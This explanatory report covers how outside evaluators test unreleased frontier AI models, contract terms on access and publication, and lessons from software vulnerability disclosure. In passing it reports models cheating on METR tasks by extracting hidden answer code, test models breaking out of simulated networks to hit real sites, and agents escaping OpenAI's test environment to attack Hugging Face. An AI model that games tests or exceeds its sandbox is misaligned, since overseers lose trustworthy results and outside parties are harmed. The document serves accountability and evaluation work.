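# Access, disclosure and safe harbor terms for outside testers of frontier AI models

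## Who tests unreleased AI models, and what a testing agreement contains

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Once a developer has released such a model, anyone with an account can test it and, within the terms of service, write about the results. An unreleased model runs only on systems that the developer controls, so an outsider can test it only if the developer agrees. The developer can set conditions on which version the outsider may use, for how long, and what they may publish afterwards. Such testing is usually called pre-release or pre-deployment evaluation, and the outside organizations and people who do it are called evaluators.

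Developers have their own reasons to let outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions blind spots and the risk that a company's own tests merely confirm what its staff already believe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that outside tests can also serve the public by making a developer accountable, if the evaluator may publish the results. The testing agreement determines whether it may.

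### The evaluators

Five private organizations and two government bodies have done much of the testing that developers have written about.

- METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer and do not just answer questions. METR began by measuring what agents can do, and now also asks whether anyone would detect and contain actions that no human intended.
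- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for example by undermining the controls on itself or on its successors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to elicit).
- SecureBio looks for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, with tools such as its Virology Capabilities Test.
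- Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models' hacking abilities and tries to break the safeguards that should stop people from misusing them.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests for abilities that bear on national security, including cyberattack, chemistry and biology.

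The government bodies work under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the company's own account of the results. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. Combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent produced an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI began work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. It searched for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of requests, and its work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By November 2026, CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were informally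 reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about its independence.

Stein-Perlman distinguishes red-teaming from evaluation in the stricter sense. In red-teaming, several experts in a field such as bioengineering each spend about ten hours trying, however they like, to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. An evaluation team runs standardized and partly automated tests that it may have spent some 10,000 hours developing. The figures are rough, but he uses them to argue that a developer with many red-teamers may still lack an outside evaluation.

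### The course of an engagement

Two of METR's engagements with OpenAI, on GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, together show how a test runs from start to finish.

Testing begins with scoping, in which the developer and the outside tester agree on what question to answer and how. At OpenAI, an outside group may run its own tests, review the company's methods, or supply subject experts who try the model and report what they found. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI asked them to review its own, and changed some of its procedure on their advice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran its own tests of whether the model could fully automate AI research, which would put it at the "Critical" level for self-improvement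 in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks.

The scope of a test also includes the software used to run the model. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An agent, however, needs a harness, the program through which it runs commands and receives the results. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

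The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement. METR also has internal confidentiality rules, and its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

Next, the evaluator receives a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. METR (2026) reported that for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which lets outside programs query a model that stays on the developer's servers. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

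The checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the model later released to the public. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given evaluators of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the safeguards in the released model.

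Testing itself can be inconclusive. METR set out to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate swung with the treatment of these attempts:

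| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical level, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator's conclusion may therefore depend on information that only the developer can release.

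The evaluator reports privately to the developer, which then reviews what the evaluator plans to publish. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, according to an online comment by METR's Lucas Sato. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. It also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

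Findings then reach the public in two ways. The developer summarizes them in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe tests and risks. The GPT-5 card, for example, has a section on METR's work. The evaluator may also publish a fuller report. METR's GPT-5 report omits details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. According to Sato, these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

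### What the contract has to settle

*Scope of access* covers which versions of the model the evaluator may use, with which safeguards switched off, for how long, and whether the evaluator also sees internal records or talks to staff. Stein-Perlman explains why an evaluator should get more access than a customer. If experts can't draw a dangerous ability out of a model with no safety filters and no training to refuse harmful requests, users who face both barriers will probably fail too. A failed attempt against the fully protected product is weaker evidence, since someone else may find a way past the protections. Assessing the danger from theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) calls for even deeper access, because a thief could do anything with them. Timing also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*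 (2026) complains that until recently evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

*Confidentiality* clauses define what the evaluator must keep secret. This can include the terms of the agreement itself, as in the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published.

Agreements differ in how much control the developer has over what the evaluator publishes. Under an *approval right*, the evaluator may publish nothing without the developer's written consent. A *redaction right* lets the developer remove specified kinds of information, such as trade secrets, but not suppress the rest. An evaluator has *editorial control* if it decides what its report concludes and how to word those conclusions. Redaction can still deprive readers of important evidence. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about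 risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A contract may also delay publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before the findings come out, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

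*Transparency about terms* is the evaluator's right to say publicly what access it had, what the developer refused, and how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If the terms are confidential, the evaluator needs explicit permission to disclose this information. Without that permission, readers cannot tell a thorough test from a constrained one.

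*Payment* may be money, free use of the model, or both. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and says that no payment depends on the results. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI covers computing costs but pays no fee.

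*Protection from retaliation* is a developer's promise not to sue testers, close their accounts or exclude them from the next round of tests because of an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such promise. Evaluators may feel pressure even without a threat. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR stood by its conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the study's design and some of its judgment calls. For example, it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

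### From occasional tests to evaluators on site

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. In 2024 Stein-Perlman reviewed the public record company by company and found that such access was not routine, although many people in AI safety assumed it was. He could identify only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had apparently given UK AISI access to its Gemini models, but only to versions with safety training in place, and it did not let testers retrain them. For Anthropic and OpenAI he listed "Currently nothing". The large American developers had promised the White House external red-teaming, and several reported doing it, but he did not consider this a substitute for sharing models with evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic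 said that its work with METR had required significant science and engineering support, but Stein-Perlman doubted that basic access could be so hard to provide. His survey could not cover sharing that both sides kept secret.

Access widened over the next two years. In 2025 OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of o3. In 2026 evaluators began to examine AI companies as well as their models. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Between August and October a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did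 not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

Public alarm sped up the change. After details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its systems, records or staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

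OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Researchers told NPR that the access fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought it plausible that the program met OpenAI's commitments under the accord, and welcomed it as a voluntary step. In early December, AI companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

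There are four competing views on what the terms of such testing should be. Developers, most explicitly OpenAI, think they should approve what evaluators publish, because developers share confidential information and can catch factual errors. Advocates of a safe harbor want a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans. Evaluators such as Apollo Research accept that secrets may be redacted, but want control over their own conclusions and access close to that of an employee. Others want law or professional standards, rather than private negotiation, to determine what evaluators may see and must report.

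## How software security sets deadlines and embargoes for disclosing flaws

The terms "coordinated disclosure", "embargo" and "bug bounty" come from software security, where companies and outside researchers have argued since the 1990s over who decides when a flaw becomes public. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files. The vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the program, can fix it with an update, or patch. Until users install the patch, anyone who knows of the flaw can use it to attack them.

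### From silence to deadlines

Vendors wanted researchers to say nothing until a patch was ready, since publishing earlier tells attackers about a flaw before users can protect themselves. Researchers found that silence removed the vendor's reason to hurry. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. Other researchers practiced "full disclosure," publishing flaws immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code.

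Coordinated disclosure is a compromise where the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the vendor a limited time to fix it. (Project Zero uses the term for the older practice of letting the vendor set the date.) CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, adopted an early public version. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Some people criticized even that as too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys". He also thought that no policy could have satisfied both camps.

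CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for disclosure. CERT/CC considers that deadline already hard for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also argues against staying silent until a fix exists, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often go public themselves to pressure the vendor. A coordinator that promised indefinite silence would therefore lose control of the timing anyway.

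### From private report to publication

In a typical case, the finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, often with a small program that triggers it. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, then writes, tests and ships a patch. The flaw receives a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalog. The finder publishes the details after the patch comes out, or at the deadline if there is no patch.

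If the finder can't reach the vendor or wants help, a coordinator can take over. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center checks the report and contacts the vendor, though it may decline the case if the flaw is minor or staff are short. The 45 days before publication run from the first attempt at contact, so a vendor can't delay publication by not responding. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It warns the vendor before publishing and posts the vendor's own statement, even when it disagrees with the vendor.

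Two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, from investigating a report to releasing the fix. Neither sets a number of days, so any firm deadline has to come from the finder or a coordinator.

Without a deadline, a finder may wait a long time to publish. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of flaws in its products within three business days and asks the reporter to keep the details private while it works on a fix. It agrees on a publication date only once a fix or a sufficient mitigation exists. The policy covers software flaws and excludes jailbreaks. A researcher who accepts these terms without adding a deadline is accepting the same arrangement that Google's researchers gave up.

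Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and has adjusted the details several times. In February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that committed to shipping a patch within it, after cases such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. From 2021 it also gave users time to install patches by withholding the technical details for 30 days after the fix if the vendor met the deadline. The details of a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50, and those of a flaw fixed during the grace period became public by day 120.

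In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also publish an early notice about a week after each report, giving the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The team hoped to help companies that build another vendor's component into their own products, because they too have to ship the fix. Project Zero thinks the notice is of little use to attackers, since all complex software contains flaws. The public list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still growing in November 2026, when it included several reports sent to Apple on October 30.

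On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The new rule removes the grace period and the extra 30 days. The limit will drop to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day limit for flaws under active attack. Project Zero may also publish early if the vendor asks or if someone else has already revealed the details, and it will still make rare exceptions for hardware.

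### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Project Zero's own figures run to July 29, 2025. They cover 1,927 flaws from the period when the grace period was available:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed it within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Vendor fixed it in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published it without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

Vendors missed the 90-day deadline on 298 flaws, then fixed 238 of them within two weeks. Project Zero granted extra time only to vendors that had promised a patch, which partly explains the quick fixes, but the cluster of fixes just after the deadline also suggests that vendors planned their work around it. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

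These numbers look far better than Google's experience under vendor-set dates, but Project Zero is judging its own policy and has no comparison group. Vendors' methods may have improved over the decade for other reasons. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so some of the gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) covers a wider set of vendors, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimates that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. The estimate measures the effect of publication, while deadlines work mostly through the threat of publication, so it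 supports the idea behind deadlines but doesn't show whether 45 or 90 days is better.

A deadline would soon lose its effect if the finder never enforced it, but enforcing it means publishing some flaws while users remain exposed. Project Zero argues that this does little harm. It usually publishes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and turning the report into a reliable attack takes skill and money. An attacker with both could probably find other flaws. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of that decision, and says vendors now examine its reports more carefully as a result. By 2025 it had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

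### Embargoes among many parties

If one vendor can fix the flaw, one private report is enough. But many flaws are in shared code, and the first company to release a patch reveals the flaw in everyone else's product. The affected parties may therefore agree on an embargo, in which they all keep the flaw secret and release their patches on the same day.

Linux has a standing arrangement for embargoes. Linux distributions, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat's products, are rival operating systems that companies and volunteers build from the same open-source code. Their security staff share a private mailing list, linux-distros, which is hosted by the Openwall project and whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. A reporter may request an embargo of up to 14 days, though Openwall prefers fewer than seven. If the flaw is in the Linux kernel, the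 core of the system, the reporter must first go to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix. The embargo therefore gives distributions a short time to prepare updates and excludes most of the time needed to develop the fix.

Members may use what they learn only to fix their own distribution or, in rare cases, to protect the systems its users depend on. They may not tell customers or colleagues who have no part in the repair. Anyone who leaks information must report the leak at once and investigate it. When the embargo ends, whoever reported the flaw must publish enough detail for people outside the list to fix it too. To join, a distribution must serve users outside its own organization, have fixed flaws promptly for at least a year, and make its case for membership in public.

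Practice has stayed close to these rules. Between January and July 2025, according to Openwall, the list handled 44 reports with a median embargo of seven days, though one lasted 20 days. But a strict cap on one channel can push secret discussion into channels with no rules. In a 2023 discussion recorded by Solar Designer in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Johannes Segitz of SUSE, a former list member, accepted that secrets are hard to keep for longer, but thought the limit drove people to circulate information elsewhere first and bring in the list late.

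Security groups also disagree about how many people to tell before a flaw is made public. CERT/CC gives early warning to anyone it trusts who can help, including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected and operators of critical infrastructure it thinks is at risk. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor and asks it not to share the report unnecessarily. In its experience, wider sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

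All three problems appeared with Spectre and Meltdown, two related sets of flaws in computer processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. The flaws let a malicious program exploit this guesswork to read memory that should be off limits, such as another program's passwords. They affected most of the world's computers, and fixing them required work from chipmakers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies.

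Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. The companies agreed to publish on January 9, 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days. The largest firms, including Microsoft and Amazon, had time to prepare. FreeBSD, a free operating system, did not learn of the flaws until late December, and the leader of the related OpenBSD project complained that only the biggest companies had received advance notice. Smaller cloud hosts were in a similar position. In a February 2018 letter to Congress, Intel acknowledged that it had not told US-CERT, the government's cybersecurity team, before the news became public, and said it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

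The embargo broke because Linux developers work in the open. Late in 2017 they rushed through a large change that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down and the developers explained little, so outsiders began to guess at its purpose. On December 26 an AMD engineer wrote publicly that his company's chips did not need the protection, and his explanation mentioned that processors run instructions speculatively. The Register, a technology news site, reported the outlines of the flaw on January 2. Google and the other companies published the next day, 216 days after Horn's report and six days ahead of plan.

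Nothing suggests that attackers used the flaws during those seven months, and without the delay far fewer patches would have been ready at publication. But two other research teams found Meltdown independently during the same period, so the insiders never fully controlled the secret. When it came out early, those who hadn't been told had to start work on patches from scratch, while attackers could already read the published papers.

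### Bounties that pay for silence

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Many companies run theirs through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and some keep them private, open only to invited researchers. The terms may forbid researchers from revealing a flaw without the company's consent, or even from saying that the program exists.

Jonathan Leitschuh faced this choice in 2019, after discovering that a website could pull a Mac user into a Zoom call with the camera on. Zoom invited him to its private bounty program, but he declined because the terms would have barred him from publishing even after a fix. Instead, he gave the company 90 days before he would publish. Zoom said that such confidentiality terms were common in private programs. It defended the design at first, but removed the component responsible within days of Leitschuh's publication in July. As in the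 pattern Google's researchers described, the private report alone had not produced an adequate repair.

Critics think platforms have an incentive to sell such silence because vendors are their customers. Porup (2020), in *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say*, reported objections from several experts, including Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer at HackerOne. They argued that a company could pay researchers, bind them to a confidentiality agreement and then leave the flaw unfixed, with no deadline. The platforms present private programs as a sensible start for companies that cannot yet handle reports from thousands of strangers, and point out that researchers join voluntarily. Many platforms also support publication when the company and the researcher both agree.

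That reply justifies limiting who may take part and keeping the flaw secret while the vendor works on a patch, but it is much less convincing as a reason for secrecy after the patch or without a time limit. Some researchers refuse such terms. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks and researches software flaws, rules out any program that prohibits public disclosure or tries to control the firm's work. VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days, with no extensions. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effect of a confidentiality agreement before they report anything, because they may not be free to choose afterwards. Anti-hacking law can add to the pressure on finders.

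### The strain from flaws found by AI

Long deadlines rest on the assumptions that a privately reported flaw will probably stay secret for months and that vendors receive few enough reports to deal with them. AI has weakened both assumptions. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can use the same tools. They can also study a new patch and work out almost immediately what it fixes, so the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing updates gave users a false sense of secrecy.

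The same development makes it riskier to publish an unfixed flaw, because turning a report into an attack now takes less skill and money than Project Zero's earlier defense assumed. Vendors told the team that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users before companies had improved their methods. They also feared having to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, and thought some vendors might stop trying to meet deadlines they considered impossible. Project Zero shortened the deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

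Anthropic reports flaws that its models find in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also says that different parties are finding the same flaws independently more often as models improve. From January 1, 2027, its deadline for vendors will fall from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Project Zero sets a single deadline for every flaw it reports, reasoning that severity affects the damage from an attack but not the likelihood that attackers will find the flaw.

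The Linux kernel's developers have moved furthest away from embargoes. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November update under which people who find a flaw with AI send the fix straight to the public patch process. They leave out the exploit details and privately send maintainers the code that triggers the flaw. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such flaws at nearly the same time, "often on the same day", so an embargo would only delay the repair. Maintainers of other projects had reached similar views by spring. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) links to comments from the developers of several widely used servers for internet addresses.

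GNOME (2026), a project that makes a desktop for Linux, rejected immediate disclosure as unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressed to fix everything urgently. Instead, it shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. Its security contact thought this would probably have helped even without AI, because volunteers often step in only after a flaw becomes public. Fox (2026) of Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not displace a process built on human judgment and trust.

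By December 2026 the main limits looked like this:

| Organization | Limit in December 2026 | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Longer or shorter in special cases |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 or 45 days from January 2027, depending on severity |
| GNOME | 30 days | 90 days for reports before August 2026 |
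| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| linux-distros list | 14 days | Under 7 days preferred |

Maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as they are reported. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic lists many of the flaws found in open-source projects in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger's November 2 version by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity. Of 7,349 entries, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. The rest were duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn (419).

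The recent trend looked worse than the overall total. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes. Over the same two months, duplicates rose from two to well over a thousand. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If that explains most of the duplicates, they support Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines.

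Garrity's criticism goes too far in comparing the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, because those findings are candidates produced by models. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also omits some repairs. Garrity himself has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes it lists, and companies such as Microsoft and Cisco don't appear there when they find and patch flaws in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher count from Anthropic of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Even by that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the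 flaws.

Both those who report flaws and those who maintain the software are short of people to do the work. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The service scans projects that opt in and leaves their maintainers to check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and was undecided on nine.

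Shorter deadlines will not increase the number of maintainers available to fix flaws. Anthropic has already found its 90-day limit hard to enforce. By mid-November it was still withholding high-severity and critical flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Its new limits also exempt findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic has promised to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

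## The developers' case for approving what testers publish

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", and it released excerpts from the contracts that give it this power. It asks for this right in return for letting evaluators test unreleased models, which they can't do without its permission. Anyone who finds a flaw in released software can set a deadline for publishing it, because they didn't need the vendor's permission to look.

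### What developers stand to lose

Evaluators learn things about an unreleased model that a competitor would like to know, such as how capable it is and how it reasons. For GPT-5, OpenAI shared early checkpoints and some of its own test results, and it let several groups read the chain of thought. Subject experts also worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. In the United States, a company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer has to restrict what evaluators may repeat. Some of this information loses its value at launch, when customers can measure the model's abilities. The raw reasoning and the results of internal tests may stay valuable for longer.

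Publication can also help attackers. A report on a model's knowledge of biology may contain the prompts that elicited it, and a report on safeguards may contain a working jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them. Even a jailbreak found on a checkpoint that the public can't use may work on the version that ships. People who find software flaws deal with the same danger by delaying publication or leaving out details, and neither step requires the vendor to approve the rest of the report.

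Evaluators also make mistakes. According to the Forum, their methods vary in quality, few people have both skill in testing AI and deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. A slightly different prompt, a different scoring method or a different amount of randomness in the model's answers can change how a model performs. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* therefore calls for assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The developer may be the only party able to notice that a tester used the wrong settings.

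An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much such an exchange can help. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices to study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had planned to stay for two days. Their initial report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back to answer those questions. After a second report noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back again to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days there in all, and METR thought the broader data greatly strengthened the final report. But the improvement came from sharing drafts and data with the developer, which an evaluator can do without giving the developer a veto.

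Developers may also share less if they can't predict what testers will publish. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors only information and models that it intends to make public or that are ready for production, though it provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it. Each extra record or model version could lead to an unwelcome surprise, and a right to approve publication makes it safer for a cautious legal department to agree to share more. This is probably how companies behave while testing is voluntary. But the argument depends on the developer's power to refuse access, and would be much weaker if a law or a binding promise took that power away.

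### Outside tests that reached real systems

Two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described on August 4, gave developers another reason to supervise outside testing. Both happened during tests of hacking ability, in which evaluators had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

UK AISI had built simulated computer networks for the models to attack. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally detect hacking. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Some models then acted outside the simulation. The institute counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The test began on July 25, and security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers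 on July 28. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. The institute told OpenAI on August 3.

Irregular meant to run its test without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. An OpenAI model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, paused the tests and notified the affected parties. In response to both incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests and when testers may have internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover how testers isolate and monitor models, stop a test and report an accident.

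These events are a good reason to let developers help set the conditions of a dangerous test. A model with its safeguards lowered can harm people who never agreed to take part, and an evaluator's own security may not be enough to contain it. There is also a case for a short delay before publishing, since an early account of an accident could reveal a weakness to attackers before the victim has fixed it. Neither point justifies giving developers control over an evaluator's conclusions. Developers' own tests go wrong too, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's test environment.

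Confidentiality can also hide how far a shared fault has spread. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the same problem in Irregular's testing had led to incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked whether other clients were affected, Irregular's spokesperson said its investigation was still under way and declined to give details. If Irregular's contracts with other clients resembled OpenAI's published terms, it would probably have needed permission to name them anyway.

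### OpenAI's contract terms

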